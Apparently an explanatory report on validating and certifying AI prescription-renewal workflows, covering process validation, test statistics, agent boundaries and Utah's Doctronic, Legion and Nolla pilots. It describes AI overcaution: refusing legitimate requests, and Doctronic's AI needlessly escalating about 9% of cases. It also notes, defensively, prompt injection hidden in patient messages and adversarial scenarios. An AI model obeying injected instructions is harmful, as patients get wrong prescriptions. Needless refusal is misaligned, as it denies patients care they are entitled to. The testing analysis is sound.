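Permissions belong in the code and the pharmacy system, where the model can't alter them. If a message contains hidden instructions to prescribe an opioid, the worst the model can do is fill in the form falsely, and the code will reject any drug that isn't on the list of 40. But hidden text could also cause the model to leave out a symptom, and permissions wouldn't prevent that.

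### The configuration record

Besides defining what the workflow may do, the specification includes a configuration record that identifies the build the clinic tested. The record lists the model's supplier and version, both prompts, the settings that control how much the model's replies vary, the form's layout, the code version, the drug list, and every threshold and permission. If the running system differs from the record in any of these, the test results are for a different system.

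Naming a single model may not be enough to define the workflow. If the clinic used a service like Fable 5, which passes blocked requests to an older model, the clinic would have to list and test both models, or have its code escalate any reply from the older one.

US device makers already have to record design changes and approvals in a "device master record", but the public sees little of this. Innolitics found that the FDA's public documents on UpDoc don't identify the foundation model, version, prompts or settings. The confidential application may contain these details, which companies have commercial reasons to keep private. Still, a hospital that buys such a product cannot compare what it is running with what the FDA reviewed.

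Even a complete record won't show that a supplier has altered a hosted model without renaming it. The clinic would have to rerun its tests to find out.

### Boundaries that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose the software company instead asks for a certificate that its product "helps patients manage their medicines". That description would cover answering questions about side effects, missed doses and herbal remedies, as well as renewing prescriptions. In the formula R = E[u(x)], nobody could define the population D from which x is drawn, so testers couldn't take a fair sample. They would probably fall back on general medical questions, and the clinic would learn little more from the certificate than from an approval of the model.

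A list of permitted outputs limits a workflow better than a disclaimer does. In its discussion paper, the FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, according to Innolitics, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* describes scan-reading software, probably built on a general model, that the FDA cleared for seven findings even though the model might be able to detect many more. The maker can add findings later as it gathers evidence.

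A boundary can also be so narrow that people work around it. If the clinic receives 1,000 requests a month and its rules escalate 700 of them, reviewing each for five minutes takes about 58 hours of a clinician's time, and a tired clinician may begin approving them unread. Patients may learn that mentioning a cough delays their tablets by a day, and stop mentioning it. A receptionist trying to help may log in as a patient who has phoned and enter a simpler request than the one she heard.

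Workarounds like these also make the log unreliable as evidence. It fills up with simple requests like those in the test, because the awkward details never reach the software. The clinic could detect this by comparing messages from before and after the launch. If the share that mention a symptom has fallen from 12% to 4%, the drop is probably due to workarounds rather than healthier patients.

The discussion paper treats excessive caution as a fault too, and counts sending every patient to the emergency department as harm. One of the ten kinds of test it proposes checks whether a device stays within its scope during long conversations and deliberate attacks, and a device that refuses legitimate requests also fails.

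### Boundaries for agents

Nobody can write down an agent's steps beforehand, so the usual substitute is a list of the actions it may take. Tuan and Sanyal call their version an "operational envelope" and define it as ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩. Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subjects the agent may deal with, Φ the safety conditions that must always hold, Γ the regulations that apply, and Λ the level of autonomy. A run complies if every step, in whatever order, uses an action in Π, stays within Σ, and breaks none of the rules in Φ and Γ.

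One example is an agent that helps a US financial company detect money laundering. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of official report and escalate. It may not approve a loan or make a trade, and it must never tell a customer that it has filed a report about them. Its autonomy level lets it act within these limits but requires it to escalate when unsure. The design requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at higher levels of autonomy.

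Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. Code can block a trade with complete reliability because the agent needs a particular tool to make one. Keeping a report secret is harder, since an agent can give it away with a hint, and another model or a person would have to judge whether a sentence did so.

Limits on single steps can also fail to prevent harm that builds up over several steps. If the clinic used an agent, each renewal might be within the rules, but three in a week would leave a patient with nine months of tablets. The envelope can prevent this only if the agent's recorded state includes its past actions, so that a rule can refer to them. An agent can also follow every rule and still be wrong, for example by renewing a drug that a hospital doctor stopped last week. The envelope limits the damage the agent can do, but the clinic still has to measure how often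 the agent reaches the right result.

Covington reports that the FDA has asked whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight, but the agency hasn't proposed separate rules for them. The tests in its discussion paper would check whether an agent plans within its safety limits, detects tool failures, and stops for human input before doing anything irreversible.

An agent can probably have a boundary worth certifying if it has few tools and each does one narrow thing. The clinic could let an agent search a single patient's record in any order if it could otherwise only renew a listed drug at the same dose, send a preset message or escalate. The case for a certificate weakens once the agent has a general-purpose tool. With a web browser or a command line, it could do almost anything, and even if it could only write its own messages to patients, it could give medical advice on any subject.

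## Testing a workflow before approval

Limits on what a workflow may do don't show how often it does the job properly. Manufacturers had to measure how often physical processes worked properly long before anyone tried this with AI, and the FDA issued its first guidance on such measurement in 1987.

### When inspection is not enough

When manufacturers can't fully test a product without destroying it, they rely on process validation, which is documented evidence that a process consistently gives results that meet its specification. The surest way to measure a weld's strength, for example, is to pull it apart. Opening a vial of injectable medicine to look for bacteria ruins it, and opening only a few from each batch could easily miss a contaminated one.

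The Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF) was a voluntary group of medical-device regulators and manufacturers. Its *Quality Management Systems* (2004) contains a decision tree for choosing between checking a product and validating the process. Checking is enough if the manufacturer can measure the output afterwards, and if doing so is affordable and removes any unacceptable risk. Otherwise, the manufacturer validates the process or redesigns it. The document lists sterilisation, sterile filling and heat treatment as processes to validate, and manual cutting as a process for which checking the product may be enough.

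The clinic can apply the same test to each part of its workflow. Comparing the dose on every renewal with the dose in the record is ordinary checking that code can do. But someone has to reread the patient's message to find out whether the model left a symptom off the form, and if a pharmacist does that for every request, the workflow saves the clinic very little time. If the clinic wants to send renewals without human review, it has to validate the step in which the model reads the message.

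### Installation, operation and performance

Manufacturers usually validate a process in three phases. In installation qualification, they confirm that the equipment matches its specification and is set up correctly. In operational qualification, they test the process under the worst conditions it should handle and set the limits within which it must run. In performance qualification, they run the process under normal conditions and show that it keeps producing acceptable results.

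| Phase | A machine that seals sterile packs | The clinic's workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Check the wiring and the calibration of the heater | Compare every version and setting with the configuration record; confirm that the code fetches the right patient's record and blocks forbidden drugs |
| Operation | Seal packs at the hottest, coolest, fastest and slowest permitted settings, then test the seals | Send long, misspelt and contradictory messages, some with hidden instructions; cut off the model's replies halfway |
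| Performance | Run ordinary shifts with ordinary staff and materials, and sample the packs | Process real requests with the workflow's actions switched off, while pharmacists decide the same requests separately |

The GHTF also recommends challenge tests for safeguards. The manufacturer tests a backup power supply by cutting the power, and tests a bubble sensor on a tube by putting bubbles in the tube. The clinic could deliberately enter the wrong drug on a form and see whether the code escalates.

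An equipment supplier's tests can guide this work, but the GHTF considers relying on them alone usually not enough, because the manufacturer is responsible for deciding whether the equipment suits its product. The same reasoning applies to a language model's published test results.

Operational qualification is a weak point in the comparison with machinery. If seals hold at 120°C and at 140°C, an engineer can reasonably expect them to hold at 130°C. Patients' messages don't lie along a scale like that. A model that recognises "dry cough" and "coughing at night" may still miss "hacking away since spring". The clinic therefore learns less about the cases in between by testing the extremes, and needs a larger sample of ordinary messages to compensate.

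### The FDA's three stages

Many drug companies used to treat three good batches in a row as proof that a process worked. Yang points out in *Process Validation* that the chance of future batches passing is still unknown after three good ones. A process that spoiled one batch in three would still produce three good ones in a row about 30% of the time.

The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) extends validation over the whole life of a drug-making process. In the first stage, process design, manufacturers learn what makes the results vary and decide how to control it. At this stage, the clinic would read old requests to see how patients describe their symptoms and which records tend to be out of date, and then choose its escalation rules.

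The second stage, process qualification, covers much of the same work as the GHTF's three phases. A drug company must complete it before selling the product. The company first writes a protocol that states the operating conditions, the tests, the number of samples, the statistical methods and what counts as a pass. The people who will normally do the work carry out each step. The company can't exclude awkward data without a documented scientific reason.

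Writing the protocol first matters even more for AI, because a prompt is easy to change. If the clinic finds two failures in 300 test messages and edits the prompt until all 300 pass, it has shown only that the prompt works on those messages. It needs to test the prompt on new messages to support a claim about future patients.

In the third stage, continued process verification, the company keeps collecting data during normal production to confirm that the process remains in control. The FDA recommends sampling as heavily as in the second stage until there is enough data to estimate how much the results vary. For the clinic, this means pharmacists would review a large share of renewals for the first few months. If the process changes later, the company may have to repeat some of the earlier work.

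Although the guidance is not binding, US law does require drug manufacturers to validate their processes.

### Scaling the tests to the risk

Testing every function of a program this thoroughly would be expensive, and much of the effort would go into functions that can't hurt anyone. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced a version from September 2025, describes how device makers can match their testing to the risk. It covers software they use to make devices or manage quality, including AI tools and automated workflows, but not the software in the devices themselves. It therefore wouldn't govern the clinic, but the clinic could use the same method.

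The manufacturer considers each function separately and works out what could foreseeably happen if it failed. A function has "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. In one of the FDA's examples, a program orders materials and sends them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The risk is not high because that person should catch a mix-up. In a second example, the risk is high because the program also does the checking and no qualified person looks at the materials before use.

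For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests considering scripted tests, in which the tester writes down the steps and the expected results beforehand. For the rest, a tester may explore the software and try to break it. Either way, the manufacturer records the intended use, the risk analysis, what it tested, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the testing and when. The FDA's sample record is for a spreadsheet that graphs defects. The tester typed text into a number field and got an error. The company then restricted the field to numbers, and the spreadsheet passed a second test.

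By this method, reading messages for symptoms would be a high-risk function of the clinic's software, while picking a refusal message from a fixed list would probably be lower-risk. As with the safety classes in IEC 62304, having a pharmacist approve each renewal could lower the first function's rating, but only if she would notice the error. A missing symptom is harder to spot than the wrong box of parts. The clinic should also test the pharmacist's check by including some forms with known omissions.

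### Certificates for management systems

A software company may show the clinic a certificate under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, or ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for managing AI. These certificates concern how a company runs itself. An auditor checks whether the part of the business covered by the certificate has set objectives, assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, kept records and corrected mistakes.

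ISO 9001 requires a company to validate processes whose results it can't check later, so an auditor might ask for a validation report. But auditors look at only a sample of a company's work, and the certificate doesn't give a failure rate for any one process. A company could hold both certificates and still sell a renewal workflow that misses one cough in ten.

The FDA treats a vendor's certificates as one source of information, alongside audits and the vendor's development records. For some low-risk functions, it accepts that the vendor's work may be all the assurance a manufacturer needs. The clinic would still need its own test results for the step that reads patients' messages.

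### How many cases to test

The clinic must specify in its protocol how many requests it will test. Suppose the workflow's true failure rate is p, and the test cases are independent and drawn at random from the requests it will handle. The chance that n cases all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible failure rate after a test with no failures, testers set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

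If a workflow handles 300 test cases without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure. If the tester finds failures, the 1% claim needs more cases, about 475 with one failure and 630 with two. The clinic has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it plans for 300, sees one failure and continues to 475, it gets two chances to pass, and its confidence falls a little under 95%.

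The formula also relies on some assumptions that are easy to break:

- If a tester makes 300 messages by rewording 30 originals, the sample may be worth little more than 30 cases, which support only "below 10%".
- A clean result for everyone says much less about a small group. If 15 of the 300 requests come from patients over 85, the upper bound for those patients is about 18%.
- The people marking the test can miss failures. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean cases support "below 2%".

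Rare harms are much harder to find this way. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 12% chance of appearing at least once in 1,250 cases, since 1 − 0.9999^1,250 is about 0.12. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the clinic would need to test about 30,000 cases, or two and a half years of requests at 1,000 a month. If 500 clinics of that size used the same software, the harm would happen about 50 times a month.

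Testers need fewer requests to check for harms they have already thought of. Suppose one message in 500 mentions a pregnancy. The clinic could write 300 such messages and run them through the workflow. If the model catches every pregnancy, the clinic can say that the model misses fewer than 1% of them, or fewer than one in 50,000 requests overall. Supporting that figure with randomly chosen requests would take about 150,000. But the invented messages have to resemble real ones, and this method can't test for a harm nobody has thought of.

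### How errors add up over several steps

A workflow can be unreliable even if every step is good. If ten steps each succeed 99% of the time and fail independently, all ten succeed in about 90% of cases (0.99^10). For the whole workflow to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. But failures may not be independent. If every step fails on the same difficult requests, the workflow's success rate could be as high as 99%.

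A checking step can recover much of the lost accuracy. Suppose the ten-step workflow handles 1,000 requests and gets 96 wrong. A final check that catches 90% of the errors sends 86 to a clinician and misses ten. If the check also flags 5% of the correct results, the clinician receives another 45 cases, or 131 in total. The error rate among the cases the software completes by itself falls to about 1.1%.

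These figures depend on the check catching 90% of the errors that actually occur, and a check that shares the first step's weaknesses won't. If a model doesn't recognise "hacking away" as a cough when it fills in the form, it will probably miss it again when it reviews the form. A pharmacist, a different model or a search for symptom words from a list would be more likely to catch it. The clinic can measure any of these checks by planting errors and counting how many the check finds.

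### Running the same case more than once

A language model may answer the same message differently each time. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly the model picks its words, and developers can reduce the variation by setting it to zero. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that some variation remains, because tiny rounding differences can depend on how busy the server is.

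The 3/n rule still holds. If the clinic runs each of 300 fresh requests once, as it will with real patients' requests, the sample already includes the model's randomness. Repeated runs matter most for the cases testers wrote specially. A model that misses a particular pregnancy message in one run out of ten will pass a single test of it 90% of the time.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variation between runs, differences between tasks, and uncertainty in the final estimate. The distinction affects how testers should divide a fixed number of runs between new tasks and repeats. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), scores for an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With those variances, testing 300 tasks once each would give an average score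 with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, while using the same 300 runs to test 60 tasks five times each would give about 5 points. New tasks therefore give a more precise estimate of the overall failure rate, while repeats show which tasks fail only some of the time.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* contrasts two ways researchers summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep one that works. The clinic needs pass^k because a wrong renewal goes out before anyone can try again.

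The gap between passing a task once and passing it every time can be large. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. On a set of 50 tasks, its results varied between runs on 46% of them, compared with 18% for an agent built on GPT-Sol. These rates are uncertain. The 46% came from one round of testing. In another round with the same configuration, on all 87 tasks, results varied on only 25%, and the choice of tasks doesn't fully explain the difference.

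It is unclear whether better models solve the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. It scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

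*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) suggests the opposite. It used two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, to find the causes of faults, and ran each three times. With Luna, 32% to 36% of cases succeeded in some runs but not all, depending on the method. With Sol, the figure fell to 7% or 8%, although the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. Even with Sol, the result in those inconsistent cases depended on which run the tester checked. The two works used different tasks and software, so the clinic can't assume that either result will hold for prescription requests.

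Repeating an identical message is a different test from rewording it. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, does both. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also tests whether agents recover when their tools fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

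A pass or fail mark can hide a lot of variation. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small AI models carry out 50 tasks, such as ordering tests or medication, in a simulated medical record system. They ran every task five times with identical inputs and compared the orders themselves. For one model, at a fairly high temperature, 43 tasks produced an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. Yet the benchmark failed 22 of the 43 in all five runs.

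These were small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim the rates apply to others. The other model's orders varied in only 3 of 20 tasks at a temperature close to zero. The study still gives the clinic a good reason to compare the drug, dose and outcome across runs, as well as counting passes.

In the same work, Bellibatlu and colleagues found a fault in the benchmark, which returned a success message for the agent's orders without sending them to the record system. When the researchers sent the orders themselves, the system rejected some of them. A clinic that tests its software against a simulated pharmacy could make the same mistake, so it should confirm that the simulation rejects whatever the real system would reject.

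### Certification by simulation

Writing good test cases by hand is slow. Tuan and Sanyal propose generating them automatically from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's rules, roles and measures. For each regulation, a language model writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should spot a violation. If the rule has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 at which US banks must report a cash transaction, the model adds cases just above and just below it. Other scenarios test whether the agent can be tricked into misusing each of its permitted actions. A language model then marks the agent's answers.

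Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of writing the scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and for banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each method produced 15 sets of 30 scenarios, making 1,800 scenarios across the four methods. They counted how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered and how many of 25 planted faults the tests exposed.

| How the model wrote the scenarios | Requirements covered | Planted faults exposed |
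|---|---|---|
| From the agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| From a grid of invented users and situations | 33% | 53% |
| From passages of text taken from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| From the full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology clearly beat the grid of invented users on coverage, and did so again when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods was too small to be statistically reliable. It exposed the fewest faults in the main experiment, though not with the other two models. Coverage is a poor substitute for finding faults because a scenario can mention a rule without putting the agent in a position to break it.

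The design calls for scenarios that cover at least 95% of the applicable rules, about twice what the best method achieved. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate needed for approval. Tuan and Sanyal describe their pass marks as illustrative and have not compared them with how agents fare in real use. The software that would run the simulations and block unapproved agents is still a proposal.

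Even an agent that passed all 30 scenarios in a set could have a failure rate of nearly 10%, by the formula above. That calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample of real cases, but a model wrote them to cover a list of rules. The pass rate therefore can't substitute for R, the share of its own cases that a workflow gets right. The scenarios would be more useful in operational qualification, to find weaknesses quickly before the clinic spends its pharmacists' time on real requests.

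The results also need independent confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios for the main experiment and did the judging in all the experiments. One person designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. He and Sanyal plan to have outside regulatory experts review the checklist and to repeat the judging with models from other companies.

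## Removing human review in stages: Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Testing could measure how often the invented clinic's software makes mistakes, but someone would still have to decide when renewals may go out without a pharmacist reading them first. Utah is working through that decision. In January 2026 it announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for patients in the state. Physicians approve every renewal at first and are due to check fewer as evidence accumulates. The state has published the contract, some early results and much of its argument with doctors who object.

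### The legal permission

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency in charge of the rule also signs.

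The office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed their contract on October 23 and 24, 2025. The published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. For 12 months, the division will not penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises renewals as agreed, and it gives similar protection to the physicians whose names go on them. Patients keep their right to sue. The office or the company can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason.

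Utah calls this "regulatory mitigation", and the contract states that it is not an endorsement or approval of Doctronic's technology. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an agreement as a decision that a use is "worth studying under supervision". Utah has given only an authorisation, not a validation, certification or endorsement, and gave it partly to obtain evidence that did not exist. Patients could understandably miss the distinction, since the state's news release was headed *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

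### From request to pharmacy

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, describes the workflow. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside service. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software matches the name to her identity and reads the drug and dose. If that fails, the process stops and she gets an email address for technical support.

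Next, the software queries Surescripts, a network that carries US prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise, an AI assistant questions the patient about:

- how she takes the drug, why she takes it and whether it is working;
- side effects, symptoms and allergies;
- other medicines and supplements;
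- recent changes in her health, and any blood tests she should have had.

The AI compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines. It can send a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy or escalate the case to a physician, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

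The contract lists about 190 drugs that the software may renew, none of them controlled substances. Lisinopril is on the list, so the invented clinic's patient with the cough could use the service. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are on it too. Doctronic has some protection against confusing those two because it takes the drug's name from a photograph and a pharmacy record, not from what the patient types.

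Doctronic's AI does more than the model in the clinic's design, where ordinary code makes the final decision. The proposal describes a "multi-agent AI system" that itself judges whether a renewal fits the guidelines. The escalation rules therefore matter more, but some are more precise than others. A tester could easily check the rule about a different dose in the pharmacy record. Another rule requires escalation when a case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the contract doesn't give the thresholds.

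Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each group, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the physician accepted the software's decision. The company must also report complaints and any patient harm it learns of, and submit a random sample of cases with names removed.

Most of the evidence before launch concerned a different task. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's two founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Those figures don't show whether the software would detect when a patient should stop taking a drug they have used for years.

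### Three phases

In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The contract as signed applied this phase to the first 250 patients. In the second phase, covering the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. In the third, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

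Physicians in the first two phases are supposed to assess the final decision and whether the software took an accurate history, screened properly for drug interactions and reasoned well about symptoms. The contract lists several rates to track, including physician agreement and the share of patients who ask for a human. But it sets no pass mark for any of them, so Doctronic could complete 250 reviews without anyone having said in advance what result would be good enough.

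The state later tightened the first phase. According to the office's FAQ, Doctronic could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications must now reach 250 separately. The office must also approve each move to the second phase.

Suppose blood thinners made up 4% of requests. The original 250 cases would have included about ten of them, and even if none of the ten had a problem, the true problem rate could still be as high as 26%. With 250 blood thinner cases and no problems, that limit falls to about 1.2%. But reviewing 250 cases for each of nine groups would require 2,250 prescriptions, and rarely used groups could take years.

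Counting prescriptions instead of patients also makes the evidence a little weaker than it looks. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A patient who forgets to mention her kidney disease the first time may forget it again, so her prescriptions are not independent tests.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

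Utah's later agreements do have numerical pass marks. Legion Health's software may renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The software hands the case to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

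Nolla Health's software goes further by issuing initial prescriptions. It may diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels from a short list, but not tablets. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

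| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe treatments for the skin |
| Review before issue | One physician; 250 prescriptions in each medication group | One physician; 250 requests | Two independent physicians; "hundreds of cases" |
| Mark for moving on | No figure in the signed contract | Agreement above 98% | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops |
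| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Weekly |
| Long-term review | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that the software must not handle by itself. Nolla must also report any critical failure or severe harm within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every case. That rule lets the state restore human review quickly, which a simple three-step schedule does not.

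Utah approved the Nolla pilot in October 2026, along with pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually run without human review.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, all from the first phase. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and reports that the state has since started an independent review.

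The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI escalated the other 28%. Reviewers judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

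For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, reviewer thought it right to | 193 |
| AI escalated, reviewer thought it overly cautious | 87 |

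The 91% figure better shows how the software compares with one physician, and it would fall well short of Legion's 98%. The second review, which produced the 97% figure, could only raise the 91%, because it covered only cases in which the first physician had disagreed with the AI. If second reviewers had also looked at some of the 655 renewals that the first physicians accepted, they would probably have questioned a few.

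Still, a disagreement in these figures meant that a physician wanted to know more, and the patient may well have been safe to continue. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians often disagree about the same patient, no software could match all of them 98% of the time. Legion may reach 98% more easily because its patients are stable and its drug list is narrower.

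The slides call the AI's overcaution "good". It is safer than too little caution, but it sends patients to a physician when they don't need one. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would change the software during the test. If the company loosened the rules after 200 cases, only the last 50 would be evidence about the new version, and even 50 cases without a problem would be consistent with a problem rate as high as almost 6%.

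### What a pass mark can show

To score above 98% on 250 requests, Legion's software can have physicians disagree with it on no more than four. With four disagreements, the state can be 95% confident only that the true disagreement rate is below about 3.6%. The second phase allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, which lowers that limit to about 1.6%. Software could therefore pass both stages even if physicians would disagree with about one decision in 60.

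Chance also affects whether software passes. Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% has a 13% chance of passing the first stage, while software with a rate of 1% has an 11% chance of failing it. If the state let a company try again with each new batch of 250, the 3% software would have about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts. According to the office's FAQ, missing a benchmark stops a company from advancing, but the rules for trying again matter as much as the benchmark.

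Nolla's 95% threshold is looser. Fifteen disagreements in 300 cases would meet it, and the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 7.6%. A lower threshold is reasonable for acne cream, which can do less damage than the wrong psychiatric drug. The value of the stricter-sounding requirement of no missed hard stops depends on how many patients had one, because finding no misses in a small group proves little.

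The second phase should have a higher pass mark than the first, when a physician can stop a bad renewal, because the patient may now have collected the tablets before a physician looks at the case. Legion could pass the second phase with nine disputed decisions.

### Why agreement is not the same as safety

Agreement rates measure whether a physician would have made the same decision, and physicians can be wrong. In these pilots, they may be wrong about the same patients as the software because they often rely on the information it collected. The 97% figure was explicitly based on information the AI had gathered. If the patient with the cough never mentions it, the AI recommends lisinopril, the physician sees no reason to object, and the case counts as a success.

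The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) described this gap in a May 6 memo. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but they don't reliably show recent blood tests, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a note that a hospital doctor stopped the drug. In one of the memo's examples, a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which may make the drug unsuitable. A physician who sees only the pharmacy record and the patient's answers could miss the diagnosis as easily as the AI could.

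High agreement is also easy to achieve when almost every request is routine. Suppose physicians would approve 99% of the requests Legion receives. A program that approved every request without reading it would disagree with them 1% of the time and would pass the first stage in 89% of attempts, but it would get every dangerous case wrong. Doctronic's results are more informative because its AI escalated more than a quarter of requests. If the 69% applies to all of these, and if reviewers would have renewed the ones they called overly cautious, the AI's decisions matched theirs in about 85% of all cases, compared with about 74% for a program that approved everything.

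A company can raise its agreement rate by escalating more requests to physicians. If the software renewed only the simplest half of requests, physicians would agree with nearly all of its renewals, but they would have to handle far more cases themselves. The state therefore needs to consider the agreement and escalation rates together, and it requires companies to report both. According to the FAQ, the agreements give companies no incentive to escalate less, but a company that sells quick renewals has a commercial reason to do so.

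An agreement rate counts a needless delay and a dangerous renewal equally. The state therefore has Doctronic rate the risk in each disagreement. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after launch, reports that every rated case fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are the company's own and cover only cases in which someone noticed a problem.

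To find problems that went unnoticed, researchers could follow Doctronic's patients and compare their hospital visits, side effects and missed doses with those of similar people who renew prescriptions through their own doctors. They would also have to count the harm from not renewing. The May memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so software slightly worse than a physician might still save lives if it reached people who would otherwise go without their medicines. The status page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most of those measurements were due in later phases.

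### The physicians' objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board said it had learned about the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without that decision, the board argued, patients who keep refilling can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

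The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. This was a fair answer to the demand for an immediate stop, but it did not settle the board's larger concern, which was whether the software should later renew prescriptions by itself.

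The May memo addressed one part of that concern, access to health records. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or arrange a free video appointment. It chose a milder rule under which Doctronic must recommend these options and record why a patient declines them. The office argued that many ordinary renewals are also issued without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give a patient an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. A strict rule would also shut out some patients who have no regular doctor, the group that might benefit most.

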